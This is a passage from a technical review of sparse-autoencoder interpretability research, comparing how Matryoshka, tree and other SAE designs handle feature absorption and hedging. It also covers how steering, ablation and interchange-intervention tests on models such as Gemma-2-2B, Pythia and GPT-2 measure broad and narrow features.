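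In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) argue that even this unequal relationship isn't enough. The usual criterion is activation implication, which they call activation coverage, but they found pairs with nearly perfect coverage and no connection in meaning.

Some of these pairs involve a latent that is active nearly everywhere. One latent, in an SAE for GPT-2 small, activated on about 20% of tokens. Its direction was close to the one along which the model's activations vary most, and the researchers could not interpret it. Many narrow latents had perfect coverage with it, so the criterion made it their parent.

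More selective latents can also cause problems. One responded to words about time, such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays, and coverage gave it three children. Two were special cases of time, but the third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was also weakly active on those words. Because coverage counts any activation above zero, it treats weak and strong activations the same.

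Both examples come from the researchers' own Tree SAE, where a child latent can activate only when its assigned parent does. This rule may partly explain the perfect coverage. But they also found a similar pair of unrelated latents, with 98% coverage, in a Matryoshka SAE, which has no such rule.

The search by Peng and colleagues partly protects against both problems. A latent that is active on more than 20% of texts can't be a parent, because even perfect coverage would be less than five times its usual rate. The cutoff of 0.05 removes the weakest activations, although it may not be high enough for every latent. Neither rule requires the two latents to be related in meaning.

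Cao and colleagues add a test for this, which they call the reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to recognize the tokens that activate the child and take the probe's direction, d*, as the true direction of the child's concept. With d_P and d_C as the decoder directions of parent and child, the score is

min(d* · d_C, d* · d_P)

The score is high only if both latents point towards the child's concept. A real parent should help rebuild its child, as the animal direction helps rebuild an activation for "dog". In the experiments, a pair passes if both latents' directions are among the five in the dictionary closest to the probe's. The political latent failed with "time" as its parent, while the two genuine time latents had high scores. In ordinary TopK SAEs, pairs with higher coverage were also more likely to pass, so the two criteria usually agree.

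The reconstruction condition is also not enough on its own. For a latent that responds to "Monday", the probe's direction was closer to a latent for number prefixes such as "mono-" and "poly-" than to the time latent. The tokens look alike ("Mon"), but number prefixes are not a broader category that includes Monday, and coverage rules the pair out.

The top-five rule may also reject real parents. Every animal shares the animal direction, so a probe that has to tell dogs from cats and horses could rely on the dog direction alone. The animal latent would then score close to zero, although it is the correct parent. The rule may reject distant ancestors for another reason. If "food", "potato" and "hash brown" contribute three perpendicular parts of equal length, each has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with their sum, and several latents for other potato dishes might be more similar to it.

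Pairs that pass one test and fail the other could help researchers find absorption without a list of animals. For example, the probe for a dog latent might point partly along the animal latent's direction, even though the animal latent is off on most texts about dogs. Absorption would produce this pattern. The Monday example shows that some of these pairs would be false alarms, so researchers would still have to read the texts or test the latents' effects on the model.

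## Training methods designed to keep broad features

Tests on trained SAEs can show that a broad latent has gaps, but they leave some doubt about the cause. Retraining with a different loss, while keeping the activations, dictionary width and sparsity the same, removes much of that doubt. If the parent latent no longer has gaps, the model represented the parent concept all along, and the old loss caused the gaps.

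Bussmann and colleagues ran the best-known version of this experiment, using an objective called the Matryoshka loss. They trained their SAEs on the same data as the standard SAEs from SAEBench, in the same order and with the same settings, and compared the two sets.

### The nested loss

A Matryoshka SAE takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. It has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE, but its latents have a fixed order, and the first few must be able to reconstruct the input without the rest. The researchers choose a series of sizes m₁, m₂ and so on, up to the full dictionary. The reconstruction from the first m latents is

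x̂(m) = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

and the loss adds up the errors at every size:

loss = ‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(full)‖²

The loss also includes a term that revives latents that never activate. If the full dictionary is the only size used, the loss is the same as an ordinary SAE's.

The earlier toy example shows why the extra terms discourage absorption. The parent appears alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%, and their directions, f₁ and f₂, are perpendicular. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent latent. In the complete code, it reconstructs f₁ + f₂ as f₁, with a squared error of 1. In the absorbed code, the parent latent is off, so the output is zero and the squared error is 2. Absorption therefore raises the small dictionary's mean error from 0.05 to 0.10, but lowers the L1 penalty by only about 0.03λ, or 0.08λ if the small dictionary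 has its own L1 penalty. The complete code has the lower total loss if λ is below about 0.6.

Under an L1 penalty, weakening the parent latent slightly can still reduce the total loss. If its activation falls from 1 to 1 − δ when the child is present, the small dictionary's error grows with δ², while the penalty falls roughly in proportion to δ, so the total loss falls when δ is small enough. The nested loss is therefore better at preventing the parent from turning off completely than at keeping it at full strength.

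It also protects a parent only from latents in later groups. If "animal" and "dog" are both common enough to be in the smallest dictionary, both are available in every term of the loss, so "dog" can still absorb "animal". More groups should therefore mean less absorption.

The nested dictionary sizes can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch. Bussmann and colleagues used random sizes for their small experiments and fixed ones for Gemma-2-2B, where fixed sizes scored slightly better. The Gemma SAEs use BatchTopK, which selects the active latents once, from the whole dictionary. Each smaller reconstruction then uses only the selected latents in its part of the dictionary. Early and late latents therefore share a limited number of active places, and early latents fill most of them. In one SAE with 36,864 latents and an average of 32 active, the first 2,304 latents (6% of the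 dictionary) supplied about 22 of the 32.

### From a toy tree to Gemma

The first test used synthetic data with 20 features in 20 dimensions, arranged in a tree so that a child appears only with its parent. Each sample contained 1.23 features on average. Bussmann and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 latents each. Parent latents in the ordinary SAE switched off whenever one of their children was present, while those in the Matryoshka SAE stayed active. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions almost matched the true feature directions, though some contained small traces of related features.

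The experiment on a real model used a four-layer network trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words: "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. The corresponding latent in an SAE with 1,000 latents did not activate on Lily or Sue, which each had a separate latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity also had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but its broad latent still activated on both names. This is only one example, but it is well chosen because the 300-latent SAE shows that an SAE can find the broad concept in this model.

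The largest test was on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The full dictionary had 65,536 latents, and the nested ones had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. These are the first-letter results at an average of 40 active latents, along with reconstruction:

| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

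The drop in absorption is very large for such a small loss in reconstruction quality. Some loss was expected, because absorption helps an SAE reconstruct activations efficiently with few latents. At higher L0, reconstructions from both types of SAE harmed Gemma's predictions about equally when they replaced its activations. The two percentage points of lost reconstruction may therefore come from parts of the activation that have little effect on the model's predictions.

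Bussmann and colleagues also trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and averaged each score over three sparsity levels. On almost every measure, the Matryoshka SAEs' scores held steady or improved as the number of latents increased, while those of the other types often got worse.

Experiments with variations of the loss strengthen the case that nesting reduces absorption, because absorption fell as nesting increased. With three groups instead of five, reconstruction improved but absorption got worse. With ten groups, absorption was slightly lower than with five, but reconstruction and the interpretability of the latents were worse. Giving the small dictionaries less weight also brought the results closer to those of an ordinary SAE.

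The Matryoshka latents also had less in common with one another than the BatchTopK latents did. The researchers trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions, as Leask and colleagues had done. These explained 55% of the variance for the largest BatchTopK dictionary and 42% for the Matryoshka one. The explained share grew with width for BatchTopK but hardly changed for Matryoshka. Since 42% is still substantial, many Matryoshka latents probably remain mixtures.

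On small models that play only chess or Othello, where researchers know which facts about the board an SAE should find, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other types at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the chess model has only 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents is a large number for it. Board facts such as "white knight on f3" may also form fewer deep hierarchies than words do, which would leave less absorption to prevent.

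### The small dictionaries mix features

Feature hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents for all the model's features, as the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE does. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

They demonstrate hedging with a single latent and the same toy frequencies as above. The latent should point along the parent, f₁. Instead it learned a direction with about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. The reason is easy to calculate. If the latent points at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂, and reconstructs each input as well as that direction allows, the mean squared error is

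0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

At θ = 0 this is 0.05. The minimum is about 0.038, at θ = 13°, where the direction is proportional to f₁ + 0.24f₂. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because the child never appears without the parent, so the tilt doesn't make the latent activate more often.

Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When two features were correlated, an SAE with one latent learned the first feature plus some of the second, though in this case a high enough L1 penalty prevented the mixing. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty had no effect. An SAE with two latents learned both features perfectly in each case.

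To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs, then trained both the enlarged and original SAEs on the same 250 million additional tokens. If an old latent's decoder direction included part of a feature that now has its own latent, that direction should lose the part. The "hedging degree" is how far the old decoder directions move along the new ones, minus how far they move along random directions. A new absorbing latent wouldn't affect this score much, because absorption changes which inputs activate the parent latent, not its decoder direction.

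The researchers tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. The innermost Matryoshka dictionary in the Gemma experiment has 2,048 latents, which is in that range. In a case study, the researchers added one latent to a separate SAE with 8,192 latents, and it came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. The old latent looks like a parent that had contained part of its most common child's direction.

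A Matryoshka parent latent can activate on the right inputs and still have the wrong direction. First-letter absorption scores are poorly suited to detecting this problem because they measure whether the letter latent is active and how much of the letter's direction it supplies, but not what else it adds.

In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that later latents in a Matryoshka SAE build on the same early directions, so an error in a broad latent affects every narrow latent that depends on it. For instance, if the "animal" latent contains some "dog", sentences about horses also get some "dog", and the dog latent can't subtract it because activations can't be negative.

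### Reweighting the losses

Hedging changes the parent latent's encoder so that the latent responds more strongly when a child is present, while absorption makes it respond less. Chanin and colleagues therefore propose multiplying each dictionary's loss by a weight β, hoping that the two errors will cancel.

With the toy frequencies used in the calculation above, giving the small dictionary less weight reduces hedging. In the full dictionary, a tilted parent direction causes an error whenever the parent appears alone, which pulls the direction back towards f₁. Without a sparsity penalty, the parent latent ends up containing 0.12 of the child if the small and full dictionaries count equally, and 0.05 if the small one has a weight of 0.25. With a smaller weight, a gap in the parent also adds less to the loss, so reducing the weight too far brings absorption back.

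The researchers tested the idea on one parent feature and three child features, with each child present on 15% of the parent's inputs. The small dictionary held only the parent latent. This latent showed absorption with β = 0 and hedging with a very large β, and it was nearly perfect with β = 0.25. The researchers started these SAEs at the correct solution to see whether training would move them away from it, so the experiment doesn't show that an SAE would find that solution from a random start.

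No single weight suits every child. When the three children appeared on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best weight was about 0.17. Even then, the parent latent contained a little of the most common child and showed slight absorption into the rarest. Real concepts have children of very different frequencies, so both errors will remain to some degree. The researchers suggest that separate weights for each latent might work better.

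In the Gemma-2-2B experiments, the dictionaries had 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, and each one's loss had a fixed fraction of the weight given to the next larger one's. A fraction of 1 gives the ordinary Matryoshka loss, and 0 gives an ordinary SAE. Over ten training runs per setting, a fraction of about 0.75 did better than both extremes on feature splitting, on probing with single latents and on one of two concept-removal tests, while absorption stayed low. Results on the other concept-removal test were better at higher fractions. The two tests are supposed to measure the same thing, and the researchers can't fully explain why their results differ.

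Bussmann and colleagues found in an ablation that weighting the losses in favour of the full dictionary increased absorption, and they recommended equal weights. Their finding does not necessarily contradict this result, because the two groups discounted the small dictionaries by different schedules and prioritised different scores. Both groups found that changing the weights reduced one fault but worsened another, and neither identified weights that would suit another model.

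### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

The Matryoshka loss orders the latents but doesn't record which is the parent of which. Several designs make the links explicit.

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) give each latent of an ordinary TopK SAE a small dictionary of 16 or 64 "sublatents". This dictionary runs only when its parent latent is active, activates at most one sublatent, and works in a space of four or eight dimensions. The design follows the geometry that Park and colleagues described, in which "corgi" is the sum of a dog direction and a part that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. To keep the parent latents meaningful on their own, the loss also includes a tenth of the error that remains when the sublatents are left out.

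These SAEs were trained on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. A latent for marriage had sublatents for divorce and engagement, and a latent for the Bay Area had one for Stanford. The SAEs reconstructed activations much better than a standard SAE with as many latents as they had at the top level. First-letter absorption was also lower and grew more slowly with width.

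The new SAE also had less duplication between languages. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents at the last token. On a scale from 0 (the same eight) to 16 (no overlap), English and French differed by 8.4 in the new SAE and 9.8 in the standard one. The other five language pairs showed similar improvements.

Part of the gain in reconstruction comes from having more active latents. With 32 active parents and a sublatent for each, the new SAE can use 64 latents on an input, compared with 32 in a standard SAE at the same k. The design also protects parents only from being absorbed by their own sublatents. A corgi sublatent can't replace its parent dog latent, because it can activate only when the parent does. But another top-level latent can still absorb "dog", leaving the dog latent and all of its sublatents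 off.

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, treat feature splitting as information about the hierarchy rather than as a fault. They train four SAEs together, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents, and assign most latents in each larger SAE to a parent in the next smaller one. The loss penalizes any difference between a parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the sum of its children's. The method also replaces a parent's contribution with its children's at random 5% of the time. Every 5,000 steps, it reassigns each latent to the parent with the most similar encoder row, except for the least similar 20% of latents, which get no parent.

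In one of the resulting trees, a latent for time has children for daily and longer timescales. The daily latent has children for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day. The parent exists only in the smaller SAE, and its children replace it in the larger one. Even so, absorption within each SAE fell at the larger widths. The table converts the published scores for Gemma-2-2B, where higher is better, into absorption, where lower is better.

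| Latents | Separately trained SAEs | SAEs trained as a forest |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| 4,096 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| 8,192 | 0.099 | 0.049 |
| 16,384 | 0.156 | 0.078 |

Both columns rise with width, but at 16,384 latents the joint training halves absorption while explaining almost as much of the variance (71.0% compared with 71.2%). Luo and colleagues hadn't designed the method to reduce absorption. A plausible explanation is that a wide SAE keeps some of a narrow SAE's broad categories when its latents must add up to the narrow one's latents.

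The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues puts the whole tree in one dictionary. A child latent can activate only when its assigned parent does, and a nested loss like that of the Matryoshka SAE trains the upper levels to reconstruct the input by themselves. Many children would otherwise end up under parents that rarely activate, so the method moves a child that has been inactive for 10 million tokens to a parent whose inputs still have large reconstruction errors. Even so, the Tree SAE has more dead latents than other types of SAE.

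On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption and splitting, and both did better than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than either. They also contained many more parent-child pairs that passed both of the tests described earlier, activating together and sharing a direction. The Tree SAE design guarantees that its built-in pairs pass the first test, so that part of the comparison isn't quite fair. But Tree SAEs still had more pairs when the researchers ignored the built-in tree and looked for pairs with the method they used for the other SAEs.

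The matching-pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues (2025), one of the types in the synthetic benchmark, changes the encoder instead. It chooses latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones have not reconstructed. In principle this suits a hierarchy, because once the animal latent's contribution is subtracted, what remains of "dog" is the part particular to dogs. According to Cao and colleagues, it recovered a toy hierarchy that neither an ordinary nor a Matryoshka SAE could fully reconstruct. On GPT-2 small, it had the best reconstruction of the types they compared but was worse than plain TopK on both absorption and splitting. An encoder that always takes the best fit first may choose a latent for the whole of "dog", including the animal part, which leaves nothing for the animal latent to reconstruct.

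Zhao and colleagues train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, much like a meta-SAE, but train both at once. The directions for "truck" and "jeep" might share a component for "vehicle". Because this component describes latents rather than images, it doesn't activate on a picture of a truck. It can show that narrow latents contain a broad direction, but it doesn't provide a complete vehicle detector.

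### Six kinds of SAE on images

Most of these designs were introduced with their own tests, which makes them hard to compare. Grandien and colleagues applied one set of measures to six types of SAE, trained on activations from three models given images from the CC3M collection. The models were CLIP, which learned from images with captions, DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that accepts images. Nearly all the SAEs had 6,144 latents and used 64 per input. They included two kinds of Matryoshka SAE. One nests the dictionary's width, as described above. The other keeps the whole dictionary but learns to reconstruct the input with several different numbers of active latents (k), from 64 to all 6,144.

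The researchers built the hierarchy after training for every type of autoencoder except the gated one of Muchane and colleagues, which has a built-in tree. They linked two latents as parent and child if the parent was active on about 90% of the inputs that activated the child, then removed small fragments and latents with implausibly many children. They used 500,000 images for this step and another 500,000 to evaluate the result. The CLIP results are averages over three training runs.

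| SAE type | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents below the second level | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | 11.0% |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Matryoshka, nested k | 3,341 | 1,147 | 11.2% |
| Separate groups with different sparsity penalties | 974 | 3 | 13.6% |
| Gated sub-dictionaries | 6,137 (built in) | 0 | 11.5% |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 6.1% |

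Size is a poor measure of a hierarchy's quality, so Grandien and colleagues also checked whether children were more specific than their parents, whether siblings resembled one another, and how parents and children activated together. They counted a latent as specific if the images that activate it have similar embeddings. This measure is reasonable because it rates the child as more specific than the parent in 94% of the parent-child links in ImageNet's human-made hierarchy.

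Plain TopK did surprisingly well. About a third of its latents formed a hierarchy, with children that were mostly more specific than their parents and siblings that belonged together. But when a parent was active, its children were often all inactive, and the activation strengths of parent and child were inconsistent. The SAE with separate groups was no better than TopK and often slightly worse.

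Both Matryoshka types improved on TopK in how parents and children activated together. But the version with nested widths learned mostly vague, general latents, and its children were no more specific than chance predicts. Only the version with nested k had a hierarchy of real depth. In one branch, "birds" led to chickens, and then to roosters, hens and eggs. In another, "pool" covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which look nothing alike but share a word in CLIP's captions.

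Some of this depth doesn't reflect a real taxonomy, because many of the lower latents are near-duplicates that respond to almost the same images. About 1,700 latents in the nested-k SAE had a sibling that overlapped with them on more than half of the images where either was active. Siblings overlapped by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.02 in TopK.

The gated SAE kept its parent and child features active together, as its design requires, but many of the child features had no recognizable meaning. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no visible connection to either. Muchane and colleagues found sensible child features in text, so the failure may be specific to images or to the small SAE used here, which had only 361 parents.

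The comparison doesn't measure how often each method leaves gaps in a parent, because a parent that misses more than about a tenth of a child's activations is never linked to it. The hierarchies therefore contain only pairs that are largely free of absorption. The comparison also doesn't show what happens in wide dictionaries, where the gaps in language models are worst and the Matryoshka loss has shown its largest benefit. Among the linked pairs, every type of SAE had many parents that grew weaker as their children grew stronger.

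### Does the training find a hierarchy or create one?

A loss that rewards broad latents will produce some of them whatever the data. The Matryoshka loss, which contains no information about categories, puts features that remove a lot of error early in the order. How much error a feature removes depends on how often it appears and on the square of its strength.

Early latents don't always learn the parents. Suppose the child in the toy example is three times as strong as the parent. Although the child appears on only 5% of inputs, it contributes more to the error than the parent does, so a single early latent would point mostly along the child, with a cosine of 0.88 to the child and 0.47 to the parent. The order in which features are learned can also suggest a hierarchy where none exists. If every picture shows one coloured shape and the colours are slightly stronger, a small dictionary will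 learn the colours, and the shapes will be learned later, even though shapes aren't subcategories of colours.

Explicit trees carry a greater risk of imposing a hierarchy that the model lacks, because they have parents and children by construction. All 6,137 latents in the gated SAE were placed in a hierarchy, but many of the children were meaningless. Trees also give each latent only one parent, so a latent for tomatoes must go under either fruit or cooking. Luo and colleagues let a fifth of their latents go without a parent, but they chose that proportion themselves rather than estimating it from the model.

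The first-letter results are much harder to explain as artifacts of the loss. A linear probe had already found the letter directions in Gemma's activations without using an SAE. The Matryoshka loss has no term for letters, but training with it removed most of the gaps in the letter latents. There is also separate evidence for the female-words latent in TinyStories, because an ordinary small SAE had found the same concept.

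The evidence is weaker for a hierarchy that nobody has labelled. Luo and colleagues showed a language model examples of parent and child features, and it judged far more of the pairs genuine than it did for a forest assembled from separately trained SAEs. But a language model may accept any pair that seems plausible, and Muchane and colleagues consider automated interpretability scores misleading for abstract features in particular. A better control would be to train the same kind of SAE on synthetic data that has common and rare features but no hierarchy, and count the parent-child pairs that appear. If there were nearly as many as in an SAE trained on a language model's activations, the structure would come mostly from the training method.

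### Would a wider SAE with a larger k do as well?

Special losses may be unnecessary if gaps in broad latents appear mainly because too few latents can be active. Peng and colleagues' results on text embeddings support this view. Their widest SAE, trained with an ordinary TopK loss, kept a nearly complete latent for words that begin with "a" alongside its child latents. Such SAEs also avoid the hedging that comes with a very small inner dictionary, as well as the extra training time for nested dictionaries, which Bussmann and colleagues report was about 50% with five dictionaries.

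Some of the image results are consistent with this. Plain TopK already had many sensible parent-child pairs, and the Matryoshka SAE with the deepest hierarchy was the one trained to reconstruct with more active latents. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents and children could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

This view is harder to defend for language models. Zhang and colleagues tested wide TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and found that raising k reduced absorption to about the level of the Matryoshka SAE at an L0 of 40, though the two studies define absorption somewhat differently. But raising k also made the letter latents much less precise. The Matryoshka SAE may have a similar problem, since its results don't include F1 scores for the letter latents.

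Matryoshka SAEs scored best on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, even though the researchers tried L0 values both above and below the true one. This gives some reason to think that the loss matters even when k is right. But the SAEs they tested had far fewer latents than there were features, and the argument for ordinary SAEs is about wide ones.

The opposing view therefore has good support in embeddings but little so far in the inner layers of language models. A fair test in those layers would compare ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs trained at several widths and values of k, with each type at its own best k. It would also need to report precision and recall for the parent latents, and how much of each child feature their decoder directions contain. Absorption scores alone would favour any latent that activates on nearly everything, and would not detect the hedging that the nested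 loss can cause.

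## Interventions on broad and narrow features

A latent can match a category's labels almost perfectly even if the model's output doesn't depend on it. The model may use information from another part of its activation to identify a dog as an animal. Researchers test whether the output depends on a latent by intervening on an activation partway through the model, running the remaining layers and comparing the output with the original. They can add the latent's decoder direction (steering), set the latent to zero (ablation), or give it the value it has on another input (an interchange intervention). An ablation showed that the model used the first-letter information in the "short" latent.

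### Word families in Pythia

*HiPACE* gave a formula for the sparsity penalty above which one parent latent costs less than several child latents. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this threshold in public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m. They took word families from WordNet, each with a parent noun and several children that are single tokens. For every family they computed

gap = parent's score − average of the children's scores

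where a score measures how closely a direction taken from the model's activations matches the SAE's decoder directions. At layer 6, the parent's direction is the family's average activation. At layer 11, it is the direction along which the family's activations vary most.

A family with a lower threshold should favor the parent and so have a larger gap, so threshold and gap should be negatively correlated. The researchers held the number of children constant because it affects both quantities. They chose the two scores using 50 families, fixed the procedure, and then ran it on families they hadn't used.

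| Layer | Partial correlation, first 50 families | Partial correlation, new families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 (75 families) |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 (41 families) |

A control replaced each family's children with children from other families and repeated the calculation 500 times. The effect was stronger in the real families than in every shuffled version at both layers (p = 0.002, the lowest value that 500 repeats allow). It therefore depends on which children are grouped together, not just on family size. The control doesn't match the words for frequency or other kinds of similarity, so either could still be responsible.

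Zhang and colleagues adopted this score after the test they had first registered failed. That test was based on how often a family's words share the same most active latent. It needed a correlation of −0.6 or lower to pass, and the result was +0.41. Repeating it on a different part of Pythia-160m and on the larger Pythia-410m gave +0.12 and +0.49, respectively. The researchers attribute the failure to a flaw in the measure, because small families share a latent by chance more often than large ones. But they concede that their checks only partly rule out the possibility that the theory doesn't carry over to real SAEs. Testing the replacement score on new families shows that they didn't simply fit it to the first 50, but not that it measures the right thing.

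With family size held constant, the predicted threshold depends almost entirely on how much the children differ from one another, so the correlation means that families of similar words tend to have a larger gap between parent and child scores. The layer 11 result is harder to interpret. If centering the activations removes the family's average, it also removes what the members have in common, and the remaining direction may describe a difference between them. Neither score depends on when a latent activates, so an animal latent that never activates on dogs could score as well as one that activates on all animals.

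### Steering towards the parent category

Zhang and colleagues then added family directions to the activations at layer 6 and measured how much the model's score for the correct parent category changed relative to its scores for the alternatives. These are the median changes.

| Intervention | Change in the parent category's lead (logits) |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add a child direction | +0.0523 |
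| Add the parent direction with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Add a random direction at right angles | −0.0009 |
| Remove the parent direction | −0.0086 |

The directions affect the output, since reversing their sign reverses the effect and random directions do almost nothing. But the effect is small. A change of 0.0523 raises the odds of the parent category over an alternative by about 5%.

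The child direction worked exactly as well as the parent direction, as expected if both contain what the family has in common. In the *HiPACE* model, a child's direction is v + αr, where v is the parent direction and r is specific to the child, so adding the child's direction also adds v. When α² = 0.25 and the child's direction is scaled to length 1, its component along v is about 0.89. The experiment therefore supports a shared family subspace, a small set of directions that push the model towards the parent category, but it doesn't identify one latent as the parent.

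The two medians agree to four decimal places, which would be unlikely if the directions were clearly different. In many families, the parent and child directions may have been nearly the same vector. Zhang and colleagues say the next step is to make the two directions perpendicular before adding them. If the part specific to "apple" then had no effect on "fruit" while the parent direction still did, that would be better evidence for a separate parent direction.

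Steering can't reveal when a latent fails to activate as it should, because it adds the latent's direction whether or not the latent would have activated. It shows that the direction can change the output, but not that the model normally relies on it. Removing the parent direction had only about a sixth of the effect of adding it.

### Removing a concept

Two tests in SAEBench ablate a concept's latents, setting them to zero, instead of steering with them. Karvonen and colleagues chose ablation because steering can succeed with only a few of the latents that represent a concept, while removing the concept should require finding all of them.

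Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. The researchers train it on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. They then zero the latents most closely related to gender and test the classifier on biographies with all four combinations. The score is

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

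If the biased classifier starts at 60% accuracy, ablation raises it to 74%, and an unbiased one reaches 95%, the score is 0.14/0.35 = 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist, with one probe for each. The researchers zero the latents for one class and compute

TPP = (accuracy lost by that class's probe) − (average accuracy lost by the other probes)

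An SAE scores well if removing its accountant latents harms only the accountant probe.

SCR and TPP test broad concepts indirectly. If a wide SAE has split "female" into latents for "she", "her", "mother" and hundreds of names, zeroing 20 of them would leave most of the gender information in place, so the SCR score would be low. But neither test compares a parent concept with its own child, because gender isn't the parent of "nurse", and accountants and architects are siblings. TPP may also miss absorption completely. A probe that separates accountants from architects doesn't rely on the "profession" direction they share, so which latent supplies that direction hardly affects the score.

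Most types of SAE for Gemma-2-2B got worse at spurious correlation removal (SCR) as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. One possible reason is that the 20 ablated latents are a smaller share of a wider dictionary, so Karvonen and colleagues varied the number ablated from 5 to 500. As dictionary size grew from 16,000 to 65,000 latents, only the Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs improved, and the ReLU SAEs had started with the lowest scores. In Gemma Scope SAEs, both SCR and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) scores got worse with width, up to a million latents. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting or absorption is the cause.

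Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested loss protects broad latents, did best on both tests at ordinary sparsity levels. Karvonen and colleagues reported that these SAEs had a 30–40% advantage on SCR and absorption. Bussmann and colleagues found that SCR fell and absorption got worse when they used three nested dictionaries instead of five, or gave the small dictionaries less weight. This suggests that the two measures reflect the same fault. The advantage on SCR disappeared in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics weakly. The same weakness could affect the *HiPACE* results, which come from a model of that size.

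SCR and TPP ablate SAE latents and measure the accuracy of a classifier on the resulting reconstruction. Neither runs the rest of the language model, so a good score shows that the SAE has isolated information about gender, but not that the model uses the isolated latents when it writes about nurses.

### Changing a city's country but not its continent

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests the model's own output, using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, a researcher runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo and records the values of the latents thought to represent country, then copies those values into the model while it processes a sentence about Paris. The model should now give Japan as the country of Paris but still give Europe as its continent.

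The test combines two success rates:

- Cause is how often the chosen attribute changes to the new value.
- Isolation is how often the other attributes stay the same.

The disentangle score is their average. Interchange interventions have an advantage over ablation because they set each latent to a value it takes on a real input.

Country and continent form a hierarchy, since a city in France must be in Europe. If a France latent has absorbed the Europe direction, replacing it with a Japan latent will change the continent to Asia as well, and isolation will fall. The test also requires the model to represent an impossible city that is in both Japan and Europe. A model that infers the continent from the country would fail however good the SAE was.

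Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested this pair of attributes on 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew. They trained a mask to choose which latents to copy. They compared four public SAEs with the model's plain neurons and with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the correct answers to learn the best directions for the task. The table gives success rates at layer 1, in percent.

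| Units copied | Country target: country changes | Country target: continent stays | Continent target: continent changes | Continent target: country stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 93 | 94 | 99 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 48 | 97 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 95 | 51 | 49 | 97 |
| Two SAEs from Apollo | 84–86 | 24–33 | 24–32 | 81–82 |
| Bloom's L1 SAE | 49 | 36 | 37 | 52 |

The best SAE scored 73, barely above the neurons at 71–72. At layer 5 it scored 70, below the neurons. DAS scored 94–96 at both layers, so the model has directions that separate the two facts. However, the same 40 cities appeared in training and testing, which makes the task easier for a supervised method such as DAS.

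Even a score of 73 may require very little separation between country and continent. Copying everything would always change the country, and the continent would stay the same whenever the two cities shared one. Copying nothing would always preserve the country. The neuron masks came close to both extremes, copying 89% of the neurons to change the country and 12% to change the continent. The SAE's results look similar, in that it controls the country well and gets the continent right about half the time. Absorption would produce this pattern, but neurons produce it too, so it isn't specific evidence of absorption. Some of the weaker SAEs also impaired the model's recall of facts before any copying took place, and with Bloom's SAE in place the model recalled only about half of them.

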